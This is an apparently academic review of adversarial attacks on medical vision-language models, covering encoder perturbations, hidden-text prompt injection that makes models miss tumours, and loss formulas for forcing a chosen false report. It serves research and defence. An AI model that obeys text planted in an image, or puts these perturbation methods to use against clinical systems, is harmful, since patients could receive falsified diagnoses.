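After the label-free attack, the image classifier reached an AUC of 0.923 on pictures decoded from the same codes that the linear classifier got wrong, so those codes must still have contained most of the information about the disease. However, the linear classifier applies fixed weights, so a large shift in the codes can move its weighted sum to the wrong side of the decision threshold. Its AUC of 0.239 is also well below the roughly 0.5 expected if the attack had simply scrambled the codes. One possible explanation is that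 pushing an embedding away from its starting point tends to move diseased images towards healthy ones and healthy images towards diseased ones.

The label-free attack also affects the reconstructed images. At 8/255, it lowered the AUC on MedITok's reconstructions to about 0.70. None of the six defences in the study repaired both kinds of damage.

### Equal flips, unequal movement

Comparing the label-free attack with its control gives the clearest evidence of which internal change does harm. The table shows the AUC of the linear classifier at 2/255, averaged over the three image types. Displacement is how far the embeddings moved before quantization. Its scale differs between tokenizers, so its values are comparable only within a row.

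| Tokenizer | AUC, unaltered | AUC, control | AUC, label-free | Codes flipped, control / label-free | Displacement, control / label-free |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedITok | 0.919 | 0.868 | 0.239 | 99.3% / 98.6% | 21.6 / 50.2 |
| UniTok | 0.907 | 0.886 | 0.721 | 99.0% / 99.0% | 11.3 / 22.8 |
| LlamaGen VQ-16 | 0.863 | 0.864 | 0.836 | 96.7% / 98.0% | 35.9 / 75.3 |
| FSQ | 0.855 | 0.764 | 0.769 | 96.5% / 80.6% | 1.7 / 1.8 |

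With MedITok, the control and the label-free attack each flipped about 99% of the codes. The control lowered the classifier's AUC by 0.05 and the label-free attack lowered it by 0.68, so flipping nearly all the codes is not enough to ruin the diagnosis. The study gives no confidence intervals, so small gaps in the table may be noise, but this one is far too large for noise to explain.

### The same comparison on written answers

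Loughzali and colleagues then gave perturbed images to a version of LLaVA-Med that uses MedITok as its encoder. Ma and colleagues built this version for research, to compare tokenizers, although Loughzali and colleagues call it a deployed model.

The researchers asked three questions about each of 20 images per image type. The main results cover 99 image-question pairs that the model had answered correctly before the attack. All 99 questions are about the type of scan or the part of the body, not the diagnosis.

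| Budget (−1 to 1 scale) | Label-free: codes flipped | Label-free: answers correct | Control: codes flipped | Control: answers correct | Random noise: codes flipped | Random noise: answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 98.7% | 59% | 99.5% | 96% | 28.3% | 99% |
| 4/255 | 99.8% | 13% | 99.9% | 97% | 54.5% | 99% |
| 8/255 | 100% | 1% | 100% | 98% | 74.6% | 98% |

Under the label-free attack, the flip rate was close to its maximum at the smallest budget, when most answers were still right. Between 2/255 and 8/255, the flip rate had little room to rise, but the average displacement grew from 50.6 to 71.3 and accuracy fell sharply. The control's displacement reached only 38.6 at the largest budget. The wrong answers were often absurd. For example, LLaVA-Med described both a chest X-ray and a photograph of a retina as views of the abdomen showing the liver, a mistake any clinician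 would notice.

Errors on the diagnostic questions were less obvious. At 8/255, the model reported proliferative diabetic retinopathy, an advanced eye disease in which new blood vessels grow, in a retina it had previously called normal. It also described another patient's retina as normal, although before the attack it had correctly reported bleeding and small bulges in the vessels.

The attacker could not choose which of these errors the model made. Before the attack, the model had correctly judged 10 diseased and 7 healthy retinas. At 8/255, it missed the disease in 3 of the 10 and reported disease in all 7 healthy retinas. Skin lesions showed the opposite tendency, with all 6 malignant lesions called benign but only 2 of 10 benign ones called malignant. Most answers in each set were the same after the attack, "yes" for eye disease and "benign" for skin lesions. This is consistent with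 the model losing the useful content of the image and falling back on a habitual answer, but 33 images are too few to establish that.

At 8/255, the control lowered accuracy on the retinal diagnosis from 85% to 70% (three of 20 images) and on the skin diagnosis from 80% to 60% (four of 20). Random noise did not lower either figure. Diagnosing a condition may depend on finer detail than naming a body part, so a smaller movement could be enough to change the answer. The chest X-rays don't help test this, because even without an attack the model found no pneumonia in any of the 20, including the 10 that showed it.

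### Is displacement the cause?

Loughzali and colleagues conclude that harm comes from displacement past the boundary and not from the flip. Their claim that the flip isn't the cause is well supported, at least for learned codebooks. Their claim about displacement goes further than the data, because distance alone doesn't predict the damage.

LlamaGen VQ-16 is the clearest counterexample. The label-free attack moved its embeddings about twice as far as the control did, but the AUC was still 0.836, compared with 0.864. An error in the attack may be part of the reason. This tokenizer rescales every embedding to the same length before it looks up the code, but the attack computed its margin without the rescaling. Some of the measured movement may only have changed the embeddings' lengths, which the quantizer then undid.

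MedITok's own results also suggest that the direction in which embeddings move matters. At the smallest budget, 0.5/255, the label-free attack moved its embeddings by about 16 on average, and the AUC was 0.827. The control at 2/255 moved them further, by about 22, but did slightly less damage, with an AUC of 0.868. The difference is small and may be noise, but if only distance mattered, the control should have done more damage. Mei and colleagues' result on captions supports the same conclusion, since an attack on Euclidean distance did much less harm than one on cosine similarity.

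The linear classifier or the language model receives only a code, not the displaced embedding. Displacement can therefore do harm only by changing which code replaces the original, as when 3 became 9 rather than 4. A more direct measure would be the distance between the old and new codes along the directions that the next part of the model is sensitive to. To show that displacement is the cause, an experiment would also have to hold the distance fixed and vary the direction, which none of the attacks in the study did.

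FSQ needs separate treatment because its boundaries are of another kind. Mentzer, Minnen and colleagues (2023), in *Finite Scalar Quantization*, proposed to reduce each embedding to a few numbers, usually fewer than ten, and to round each one to a small set of fixed values. Five numbers with eight possible values each, for example, give 8⁵ = 32,768 codes without any learned codebook. In the version that *Discrete Tokenization for Multimodal LLMs* (2025) sets out, the rule for each number z is:

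q(z) = round( (L/2) · tanh(z) )

Tanh keeps each coordinate within a fixed range, and L sets how many values it can be rounded to. The cells are boxes with sides parallel to the axes, and the attacker's margin is the distance to the nearest rounding threshold. The control fails on this tokenizer because it moved the embeddings almost as far as the label-free attack did (1.7 against 1.8). The two also did almost equal damage, which fits the view that damage depends on how far the embeddings move, but this result can't separate the effect of that movement from the effect of token flips.

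FSQ lost less AUC than MedITok in the table (0.09), but it started from a lower AUC, and the supervised attack reduced its AUC on reconstructed images to zero. At 8/255, the label-free attack lowered its AUC on retinal photographs from 0.954 to 0.491, which is no better than guessing.

### Does medical pretraining protect an encoder?

MedITok, an encoder trained on millions of scans, has the same architecture as UniTok, so comparing them gives a rough test of whether such training makes an encoder harder to fool with a meaningless pattern. On all three image types, MedITok was slightly better than UniTok on unaltered images and much worse under the label-free attack. At 2/255, the AUC from the codes was 0.204 for MedITok and 0.790 for UniTok on chest X-rays, 0.134 and 0.791 on retinas, and 0.378 and 0.581 on skin lesions.

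These results show that medical pretraining doesn't guarantee robustness, but they don't show that it makes an encoder weaker. Loughzali and colleagues call the comparison "suggestive rather than causal". It includes only one tokenizer on each side, and the two differ in more than their training images. Ma and colleagues started from UniTok's weights and continued training in two stages, also aligning the codes with the outputs of BiomedCLIP. The extra training, the new alignment target or the medical images could each have made the encoder more sensitive. Ma and colleagues also trained two smaller variants on 800,000 images each, one aligned with ordinary CLIP and the other with BiomedCLIP. Attacking both would show how much the alignment target matters.

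UniTok's advantage also shrinks as the budget grows. At 4/255 on the −1 to 1 scale, its average AUC from the codes was 0.52, about chance, and at 8/255 it was 0.43. The 4/255 budget is the same size as the 2/255 that Bhagwatkar and colleagues used to reduce UniTok's accuracy on everyday photographs to 7.1%.

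## When an image counts as visually unchanged

Researchers call an altered image "imperceptible" for one of three reasons: the change is within a perturbation budget, the image has a high similarity score, or a qualified reader noticed nothing. An image can meet one of these conditions and fail the others. For example, a change within a budget of 2/255 may still be visible to a radiologist.

*Adversarial Fragility and Language Vulnerability in Clinical AI* (2026) merges the first claim with the third. Its noise budget was 0.021, or about 5 grey steps out of 255 if pixel values run from 0 to 1. The paper states that visual inspection of the chest X-rays confirmed the noise was imperceptible, and it prints clean and altered images side by side. A printed figure is a weak test because a radiologist at a workstation can zoom in and change the contrast.

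Sadanandan and Behzadan (2025), in *VSF-Med*, altered radiology images and required a score of at least 0.85 on SSIM, an index of similarity to the original image. They took this to mean that people wouldn't notice the changes. Yet the changes included 5 to 20 arrows drawn on the scan and mid-grey squares 32 pixels wide, which anyone would see. Elsewhere the paper gives the threshold as 0.85 or less, the opposite requirement. Cui, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MedFM-Robust*, used the same index to grade image damage and assigned scores between 0.80 and 0.89 to the second of five severity levels.

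### What the scores measure

The maximum pixel change does not depend on how the changes are arranged. Brightening a whole scan by 8 grey steps gives the same maximum as scattering changes of +8 and −8 across it, but the scattered version looks grainy and the brightened one looks almost normal.

SSIM, the structural similarity index, does respond to arrangement. It compares two images in small windows and averages the results, and 1 means identical. The usual formula for one window is:

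SSIM = (2μₓμᵧ + c₁) / (μₓ² + μᵧ² + c₁) × (2σₓᵧ + c₂) / (σₓ² + σᵧ² + c₂)

Here μ is the average brightness of the window in each image, σ² is the variance (how much the brightness varies within the window), and σₓᵧ is the covariance, which is high when both images are bright and dark in the same places. The constants c₁ and c₂, usually about 6.5 and 58.5 for 8-bit images, prevent division by zero.

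Suppose the original image has an average brightness of 120. Brightening every pixel by 8 steps changes only the first fraction and gives a score of 0.998. If each pixel instead moves up or down by 8 steps at random, the noise adds 64 to the altered image's variance, which lowers the second fraction. The score is still 0.98 in a textured area where brightness typically varies by 40 steps, but it is 0.54 in a smooth area where brightness typically varies by only 3.

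Averaging over the whole image can hide a large local change. One of Sadanandan and Behzadan's grey squares takes up 0.4% of a 512 × 512 image and could cover a lung nodule. Even if every window touching the square scored zero, the overall SSIM would be about 0.99.

LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) measures the distance between the features that a neural network extracts from two images, so lower values mean greater similarity. Its developers tuned it to match people's judgements of how similar everyday photographs look, not their judgements of diagnostic details such as a faint line at the edge of a lung.

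Embedding similarity measures how close a particular encoder's embeddings of two images are. An encoder-only attack deliberately lowers it while keeping the pixel changes within the allowed limit, so a low value doesn't mean that a person can see the change. An encoder may also give similar embeddings to two scans that differ in one small finding, so a high value doesn't prove that the image is unchanged.

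### Why noise shows on a smooth scan

Texture helps hide noise, so grain that disappears in a photograph of grass or fur can stand out against an even grey background, as the SSIM example suggests. In a colour photograph, an attack can raise a pixel's red value and lower its green value, so that part of the change affects hue rather than brightness. In a greyscale file, the whole change affects brightness, and people see fine detail better in brightness than in colour. However, scans have their own grain, which may mask some of the added noise.

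*Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* (Pal, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) compares attacks on classifiers. Its FGSM images had conspicuous noise throughout, with an average SSIM of 0.52 and LPIPS of 0.81. PGD left fainter patterns that were still visible, especially in the lungs and the centre of the chest. The PGD images had an average SSIM of 0.81, not far below the value that Sadanandan and Behzadan took as a guarantee of invisibility.

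Display settings can make the same noise easier or harder to see. A CT scan contains many more density values than a screen has shades of grey, so viewing software applies a window, which spreads a chosen range of densities across the screen's greys. Everything outside that range appears as pure black or white, which hides any noise there. Within the window, noise can become more visible. If an attacker changes a scan by 2 grey steps on a 256-step scale covering 2,048 Hounsfield units, the change is about 16 units. In a narrow window of 80 units, that change spans a fifth of the screen's range, or about 51 grey steps.

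This calculation assumes that the attacker altered the stored scan. If the attacker altered only a copy exported for the AI model, a radiologist viewing the original would see none of the added noise at any setting. Researchers who claim that the noise is invisible therefore need to specify which file the reader saw, in which window and at what magnification.

### What happened when clinicians looked

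No published study appears to have asked clinicians to spot gradient-generated noise in scans meant for a report-writing VLM. Rating image quality, as in *When Background Matters*, is a different task. The closest evidence comes from other kinds of image alteration.

In *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*, Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021) trained generative networks to insert signs of cancer into mammograms or remove them. The altered images reversed a classifier's diagnosis in 251 of the 363 cases it had originally classified correctly. Five breast-imaging specialists, with less than a year to 14 years of experience, then judged whether mammograms were real. The two main sessions contained 436 and 440 images, half of them altered. Individual radiologists identified 29% to 71% of the altered images.

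The radiologists also mistook some real images for altered ones. In an earlier session with 100 real mammograms and no altered ones, two radiologists recognised about 90% as real, but the other three did much worse. Between the main sessions, all five studied 100 real mammograms next to their altered versions. Afterwards, two of the five were significantly worse at recognising real images, and the other three showed no significant change.

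Zhou and colleagues argue that attacks using invisible noise may be easier for an expert to catch than edits like theirs. Noise leaves the visible signs of disease in place, so a radiologist can still see a tumour the software missed. This safeguard works only if someone compares the output with the image.

Radiologists can notice that an image has been altered and still misdiagnose it. Health Imaging reported on another study of altered mammograms, in which all the radiologists could detect the modified images at the higher of two resolutions, largely because of visible artefacts. But their AUC for finding cancer fell from 0.80 to 0.37. The modifications had changed the signs of disease, and recognising an alteration doesn't reveal what the original image showed.

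Gurram (2026), in *Measuring and Attributing Evidence Sensitivity in Medical Vision-Language Models*, ran the closest reader test for models that answer in text. Software erased lesions from scans and endoscopy images and filled the gaps with plausible tissue. The edits were not designed to fool a particular model. Two trainee physicians read 128 images without knowing which were edited, and could barely tell the difference (AUC 0.54 to 0.55).

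The two trainee physicians still reported the finding in 54.7% of their readings of erased images. The erasure may have left other signs of the disease, or the trainees may have been too inclined to report a finding. This makes it harder to interpret the results for nine leading VLMs, which reported between 41.1% and 61.6% of the erased lesions. The evidence is clearest for colonoscopy, where the trainees' readings suggested that the erasure had worked and the leading models still reported 45% of the erased polyps. Two trainees are too few to settle how visible such edits are, and a study with board-certified specialists is under way.

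The result also depends on what readers are told beforehand. According to ReachMD's *Radiologists Miss Deepfake Radiographs in Reader Study* (2026), 7 of 17 radiologists noticed on their own that a set of X-rays included wholly synthetic ones. After the researchers told them, they distinguished real X-rays from synthetic ones with 75% accuracy on one set and 70% on another. A study that asks readers to look for fakes may therefore overstate what they would notice in routine work.

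A better test of adversarial noise could adapt the design of *Differences between human and machine perception in medical diagnosis*, in which ten radiologists read the same 720 mammography exams, with each exam blurred by a different amount for each radiologist. Replacing the blur with adversarial perturbations of different maximum sizes would show how large they can be before radiologists notice them, and how large before they change the diagnosis.

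### Cases at the edge of the concept

Adversarial noise is only one of several things in an image that can mislead a medical model.

| Case | Does the image look unchanged? | Optimised against a model? | Likely reason the model fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-made noise | Often claimed at small budgets, rarely tested | Yes | The noise moves the encoder's embedding |
| Faint or tiny text | Possibly, at a glance | No, a person writes it | The model treats the text as an instruction or a finding |
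| Diffusion-made edit | Mostly | Yes | The classifier relies on details that a clinician ignores, though some edits alter the apparent disease |
| X-ray generated from a rewritten report | No, it is a new image | No, the changes are random | The medical content is different |
| Ordinary noise and artefacts | Usually not | No | The damage hides detail or resembles disease |
| Rare anatomy | Nothing has changed | No | The model expects typical anatomy |

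### Text that the model reads and people overlook

Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, used 594 attacks to test whether inserted instructions could make a model ignore a cancer. They took images from 18 patients with confirmed tumours and asked four models to describe them. One inserted instruction told the model to name the organ but say that it looked healthy. The share of lesions that went unreported rose as follows:

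| Model | Without inserted text | With inserted text |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% |

These figures combine results for instructions placed in the written prompt, the image itself and a preceding image, so they don't isolate the effect of hidden text.

Clusmann and colleagues also compared large, high-contrast text with tiny text and faint text. The tiny and faint text were about as harmful as the large text for GPT-4o and Reka Core. Faint text was much less effective against the Claude models, with the miss rate falling from 69% to 14% for Claude 3 Opus and from 58% to 33% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Text that is hard for people to see can also be hard for a model to detect. Clusmann and colleagues describe the hidden text as non-obvious to human observers, and they raised the contrast of the faint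 example in their published figure so that people could read it.

*OCR-mediated modality dominance in vision-language models* (Akbasli, Ozturk and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test, with ten models and 600 brain MRI studies. The task was to determine whether a tumour was present. Median accuracy was 0.69 on clean images and 0.43 with "stealth" text, which the researchers describe as imperceptible to human reviewers. With stealth text, the median model reported a tumour in 84% of tumour-free studies. When the injected report was plainly visible, every model reported a tumour in all of them.

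In both studies, warning the model gave limited protection. Clusmann and colleagues added instructions to behave ethically, which cut the attack's success on Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 64.8% to 27.8% but didn't help the other three models. Akbasli and colleagues used a protective prompt that raised median accuracy with stealth text present from 0.43 to 0.56, still well below the accuracy on clean images.

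Text can also be visible without attracting attention. In *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support*, Zhang, Qadir and colleagues (2026) added false statements to surgical videos, including some that looked like information from the recording device. A surgeon could read this device-style text but might have no reason to. On ten clips with visible bleeding, it lowered GPT-o4-mini-high's accuracy from 0.80 to 0.50, and an obvious overlay had the same effect. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell from 1.00 to 0.93 with the device-style text and to 0.77 with the obvious overlay.

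Pixel measures can't distinguish hidden text from adversarial noise. Letters a few grey steps lighter than their background stay within the usual limit on pixel changes, while tiny white letters exceed it in a few pixels but hardly affect SSIM. Hidden text works because the model acts on its meaning, whereas noise exploits the encoder's response to a meaningless pattern. A person may be able to read the text by enlarging the image or narrowing the display window, but these adjustments would not reveal what a noise pattern does.

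### Edits that alter the medical content

Pal and colleagues' own attack rebuilds an X-ray with Stable Diffusion, an image generator. The prompt contains a placeholder word, and the attack adjusts the numbers that represent this word until the rebuilt image misleads a classifier. The attack sets no limit on how much each pixel can change. In the test for atelectasis (partial collapse of a lung), it lowered one classifier's AUC from 0.79 to 0.39. The altered images had an average SSIM of 0.91 and LPIPS of 0.17, both better than the scores of any noise attack in the comparison.

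A clinician read the edited image the same way as the original for 95.9% of the images in the atelectasis test, but for only 73.8% in the multi-disease test. In roughly a quarter of the second group, the edit seems to have changed what the X-ray showed, so a different answer from the classifier may have been reasonable. The evaluation apparently relied on one clinician, so it can't separate the effect of the edit from ordinary variation between two readings of the same image.

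*CoRPA* (Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan, 2025) departs further from the original image. It converted each chest X-ray report into a list of clinical features, randomly changed some of them, rewrote the report to match and generated a new X-ray from the rewritten text. It tested seven classifiers on the resulting 14,360 images, made from 3,590 cases. When the new report described the same disease through different signs, the attack's average success rate was 47.3%. When the report added signs of a second disease, the rate was 88.2%, but a classifier then had to rank the two diseases as its top two to count as correct.

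Those rates aren't comparable to success rates for invisible noise, because the new image is supposed to look different and the generator may not have drawn the features the report described. The classifiers were also unreliable on real X-rays, so some of the errors probably had nothing to do with the attack. Sadanandan and Behzadan cite CoRPA as showing that a VLM can overlook a pneumothorax, but Rafferty and colleagues tested only classifiers.

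### Ordinary damage and unusual bodies

Scans often contain noise, blur and other artefacts that are not attacks. Cui and colleagues tested five VLMs on samples of 500 cases with such damage, including changes to the display window. MedGemma's accuracy on medical questions fell by only 3.1 percentage points on average, while Gemini 2.5 Flash's fell by 36.1 points from 67.0%. The task mattered as much as the model. MedGemma had extra training to mark the location of a structure, but the damage still reduced its accuracy on that task from 65.4% to 22.3%.

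In *Understanding the robustness of vision-language models to medical image artefacts*, Cheng, Ong and colleagues (2025) tested models on 200 images from each of three scan types. Weak artefacts, which left the images interpretable, reduced average accuracy by 3.3% for brain MRI, 9.1% for retinal scans and 10.5% for chest X-rays, relative to the original scores. Individual results varied much more. Weak noise cut BiomedCLIP's accuracy on chest X-rays from 0.760 to 0.466, while slightly cropping brain scans raised the accuracy of one version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet by 13.3%. When artefacts made images impossible to interpret reliably, the models flagged the poor quality in fewer than 20% of cases on average.

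Good results on damaged images don't show that a model can resist an attack. In the LLaVA-Med test described earlier, almost all answers stayed correct under random noise, but almost none did under an optimised perturbation within the same size limit.

Models also fail on images that nobody has altered. *6 Fingers, 1 Kidney* (Mayer, Kalinowski and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 VLMs on 100 images of rare anatomy and 100 matching images of typical anatomy. The models' average accuracy was 71% on the typical images and 28% on the rare ones, while three medical students averaged 91.2% and 83.0%. In most of their errors, the models described typical anatomy. For patients whose kidneys had fused into one, for instance, they reported two separate kidneys in 96% of cases. Telling the models that the anatomy might be unusual typically raised accuracy by only 4 to 14 percentage points.

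Mayer and colleagues call these images "natural adversarial anatomy", although no attacker has altered them. A report that describes two healthy kidneys in a patient who does not have them could look just like the result of a targeted attack. An attack study therefore has to record what the model wrote about the unaltered image.

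## How the description changes, and how the harm is measured

Displacement describes an attack's effect inside the encoder, but a doctor acts on the written report. After an attack, the report may omit a collapsed lung, place it on the wrong side, or be nonsense. These errors differ in how much harm they can do and how easily a reader notices them.

Researchers who grade AI-written reports already have lists of such errors. *GREEN* (Ostmeier, Xu and colleagues, 2024) uses six categories. Four are simple: a false finding, a missing finding, a wrong location and a wrong severity. The other two cover comparisons with earlier scans, which the AI may leave out or may make when the radiologist's report doesn't. *CRIMSON* (Baharoon, Heintz and colleagues, 2026) keeps false and missing findings and divides errors in the details of a correctly named finding into eight kinds, including side, severity,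 measurements and degree of certainty. Attacks can also produce a report about the wrong part of the body or text that makes no sense, and neither list has a category for these.

| Change | Example for an X-ray with a small right pneumothorax | Possible consequence | Does the text alone give it away? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omitted finding | "No pneumothorax" | Nobody treats or monitors it | No |
| Invented finding | An added nodule in the left lung | Unnecessary scans or a biopsy | No |
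| Wrong side or site | "Small left pneumothorax" | Treatment on the wrong side | Only if it contradicts the patient's symptoms |
| Wrong severity | "Large right pneumothorax" | An unnecessary chest drain | No |
| Wrong body part | A description of the liver | Delay | Yes |
| Incoherent text | The same phrase over and over | Delay | Yes |

*ReEvalMed* (2025), which drew on consultations with clinicians, explains that location matters because different sites often point to different causes and treatments, and that correctly reporting a finding as absent narrows the list of possible diagnoses. In one of the paper's examples of a significant error, "No evidence of pneumothorax" becomes "Pneumothorax is present".

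A single attack can produce both obvious and subtle errors. The same attack that made LLaVA-Med describe a retina as an abdomen also made it report advanced eye disease in a retina it had previously called normal.

### Why a fluent error does more harm

A fluent but false report of a normal chest gives the radiologist no warning, unlike a report about the wrong organ, since many patients have normal chests. The radiologist can discover the error only by checking the image for the disease the report left out.

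Readable text is also a poor sign of accuracy. In *Comparative Evaluation of Generative AI Models for Chest Radiograph Report Generation* (Lim, Lee and colleagues, 2025), three chest radiologists rated reports on 478 emergency patients without knowing who or what had written them. They rated the language of Lingshu, a medical VLM, as clear in 88.0% of assessments but found an unacceptable and clinically significant miss in 43.0%. MedGemma's language was clear in 69.7% of assessments, and its reports had such a miss in 16.8%. MedGemma's reports also had a median length of 275 words, compared with five for the hospital's own radiologists, so one altered word may be easy to overlook.

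Experts may also trust a wrong suggestion over their own reading, a tendency known as automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms next to suggestions that supposedly came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers rated 82.3% and 45.5% correctly. The suggestions were single categories, not paragraphs. The review considers it plausible that confident prose makes automation bias worse, but found no study that tested this directly.

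### Forcing the model to write a chosen report

A white-box attacker can write the false report first and then compute a perturbation that makes the model produce it. If y* is the false report and y*₁, y*₂ and so on are its tokens, the loss is:

L(δ) = −[ log p(y*₁ | x + δ, prompt) + log p(y*₂ | y*₁, x + δ, prompt) + … ]

The attacker changes the pixels to reduce this loss. At each step, the attacker gives the language model the perturbed image, the prompt and the complete false report, and reads off the probability of each token in the report given the ones before it. One pass through the model provides all these probabilities, so the model doesn't have to generate a report at every step. The attacker then backpropagates the loss through the whole model to compute its gradient with respect to the pixels.

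An attack can reach a low loss and still fail. Suppose a false report has 60 tokens and differs from the model's original report mainly in one word, "no" before "pneumothorax". If the model gives 59 of the tokens a probability of 0.95 and "no" a probability of 0.01, the average loss per token is only about 0.13, the same as if every token had a probability of 0.88. Yet the model would almost certainly still report the pneumothorax. Researchers therefore have to read the text the model generates.

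Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Attention! You Vision Language Model Could Be Maliciously Manipulated*, tested how precisely such an attack can control the output of four general-purpose VLMs. Ordinary PGD failed to produce the chosen sentences on LLaVA. They attribute this to errors that build up over a long chain of token probabilities and to the abrupt corrections PGD makes when a pixel leaves the budget. Their own method uses Adam, an optimiser that smooths each step with running averages of earlier gradients. It also replaces the correction with a formula that can't leave the budget:

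x′ = lower + σ(z) × (upper − lower)

"Lower" and "upper" are the smallest and largest values the budget allows for a pixel, and σ converts any number z into one between 0 and 1. For a grey value of 120 and a budget of 8 steps, the limits are 112 and 128. The attack starts at z = 0, which gives 120, and the pixel can't pass 128 however large z becomes.

Wang and colleagues combined ten images, ten target sentences and five prompts into 500 tests per model, and GPT-4o judged whether each output met the target. The average success rate was about 90%, and the targets included the name of a conference, which was unrelated to the images. The results for Phi-3 and DeepSeek-VL are identical on four of the five prompts, which may be a copying error. The published examples of this test are single sentences on non-medical images, and radiology reports are usually longer. Longer text is harder to reproduce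 exactly when a model samples tokens according to their probabilities. A 60-token report in which every token has a probability of 0.99 comes out word for word only about 55% of the time.

Controlling the wording in this way takes longer, as Mei and colleagues measured for whole-model attacks, and the computer has to keep the language model's intermediate results in memory for the backward pass. The extra time and memory may be justified for an attacker who wants to remove a particular tumour from the report, but there is little reason to use them just to spoil it.

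### Removing and inventing findings in chest CT reports

Irshad, Kim and Kim (2026), in *No Evidence of Disease*, attacked models that write reports from three-dimensional chest CT scans. They first defined which changes to a report would be both realistic and dangerous. Their targeted attack altered both the CT volume and the text prompt that guides the report. They tested it on two recent report generators using RadGenome, a public chest CT dataset, and reported that it could make the models omit high-risk findings, such as nodules or lesions, or fabricate them. An omitted finding can lead to a missed diagnosis, and a fabricated one to an unnecessary biopsy.

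The false reports in Irshad and colleagues' attack concern findings that decide a patient's treatment, so it is much closer to the clinical danger than an attack that turns a caption into a sentence about food. They describe it as the first demonstration that leading CT report generators can be made to produce such harmful errors. Their abstract gives no success rate or perturbation budget, so it supports the claim that such attacks are possible but not an estimate of how often they work.

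The attack also requires control over both the scan and the prompt. In some hospital software the prompt may be fixed, which would leave only the scan to attack. Perturbing each input separately would show how much it contributes. Wang and colleagues found that random noise in an image changed their models' output probabilities more than replacing prompt words with synonyms did. But neither change was an optimised attack, and none of their models was built for CT.

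### One perturbation for many questions

Because a whole-model loss includes the prompt, a perturbation computed for one question may fail when a doctor asks another. Hanif, Zaheer and colleagues (2026), in *SPARTA*, tried to solve this for medical VLMs that answer questions about images. Their method adds an adjustable piece of text context and sets it against the perturbation. In outline, the attack solves:

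maximise over δ the minimum over t of L( x + δ, t, question )

Here t is the text context and L is the loss on the correct answer. The optimisation adjusts t to restore the correct answer and adjusts the perturbation δ to suppress it again. A perturbation that succeeds even with the most helpful context should also succeed when the wording changes in ordinary ways. Hanif's doctoral thesis, *On Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning-based Medical Imaging Models* (2025), presents the same approach.

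SPARTA also works in the frequency domain. Any image can be written as a sum of wave patterns, from broad shading to fine grain, and the attack changes these patterns instead of individual pixels.

On three medical VLMs and four sets of questions, SPARTA had an average success rate of 67%, compared with 62% for the baseline attack. The improvement is modest, and the baseline had already exposed most of the vulnerability. An average over as many as 12 combinations of model and question set can hide large differences between them. The abstract doesn't define success or give a budget, so the 67% is hard to compare with other studies' figures. A comparison with an encoder-only attack at the same budget would be useful, because that kind of attack computes its perturbation without using the question.

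### Why word overlap is misleading

Many studies score a generated report by how many words or phrases it shares with a radiologist's report. Suppose the radiologist wrote this 18-word report:

"The heart size is normal. The lungs are clear. There is no pleural effusion. There is no pneumothorax."

An attack that deletes only the last "no" leaves 17 words, all of which also appear in the original. Precision, the share of the new report's words that match, is 17/17. Recall, the share of the original's words that the new report covers, is 17/18. The F1 score combines the two:

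F1 = 2 × 17 / (17 + 18) ≈ 0.97

The new report scores almost perfectly, although it wrongly describes a collapsed lung in a healthy patient. By contrast, the correct report "Normal heart size. Clear lungs. No effusion or pneumothorax." has nine words, eight of which match, so its F1 score is 2 × 8 / (9 + 18), or about 0.59.

BLEU, a common score that counts matching sequences of one to four words, does even worse. Without smoothing, it gives about 0.90 to the report with the false pneumothorax and zero to the correct paraphrase, because the paraphrase shares no three-word sequence with the original. CIDEr, the caption score used in the VEAttack experiments, gives less weight to common words, including "no", which is one of the most common words in radiology reports.

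The same thing happens with real reports. *Beyond Fluency* (2026) altered spine MRI reports in controlled ways and found that harmless paraphrasing lowered BLEU by 14.2%. It lists penalties of only 6.6% for reversing a negation and 5.3% for swapping an anatomical location.

A model that ignores the image can even get a high overlap score. Parikh, Feragen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What VLMs Don't Say*, tested a VLM they had trained on chest X-rays. When it always chose the most likely next word, only 0.3% of its reports on 2,000 X-rays were distinct, or about six. Nearly all the text described normal findings. These reports scored 0.78 on BERTScore, which compares meaning using a language model's embeddings. Reports generated by random sampling, which were all different, scored 0.69. An attack that made a model call every chest normal might therefore barely lower its score, or even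 raise it.

### Scores that count clinical errors

GREEN, the measure that Ostmeier and colleagues developed, uses a language model to compare the generated report with the radiologist's. The model counts matching findings and errors that could change a patient's treatment:

GREEN = matched findings / (matched findings + clinically significant errors)

If a report has no matched findings, it scores 0. In the 18-word example, the report with the deleted "no" has three matched findings and one serious error, so it scores 3/4, or 0.75, while the correct paraphrase scores 1.

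CRIMSON gives each abnormal finding a weight of 1 if it is urgent, 0.5 if it is not urgent but would change treatment, 0.25 if it has little clinical effect, and 0 if it is harmless or expected at the patient's age. It ignores normal findings. A correct report on a healthy patient scores 1. If the report instead lists diseases the patient does not have, with a total weight of E, the score is −E/(1 + E), so a false finding of pneumothorax rated as urgent gives −0.5.

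| Change to the 18-word report | Word overlap (F1) | BLEU | GREEN | CRIMSON |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last "no" deleted | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.75 | −0.5 |
| Correct paraphrase | 0.59 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

These values follow from the formulas, assuming the language model reads both reports correctly and counts each normal statement as a finding for GREEN.

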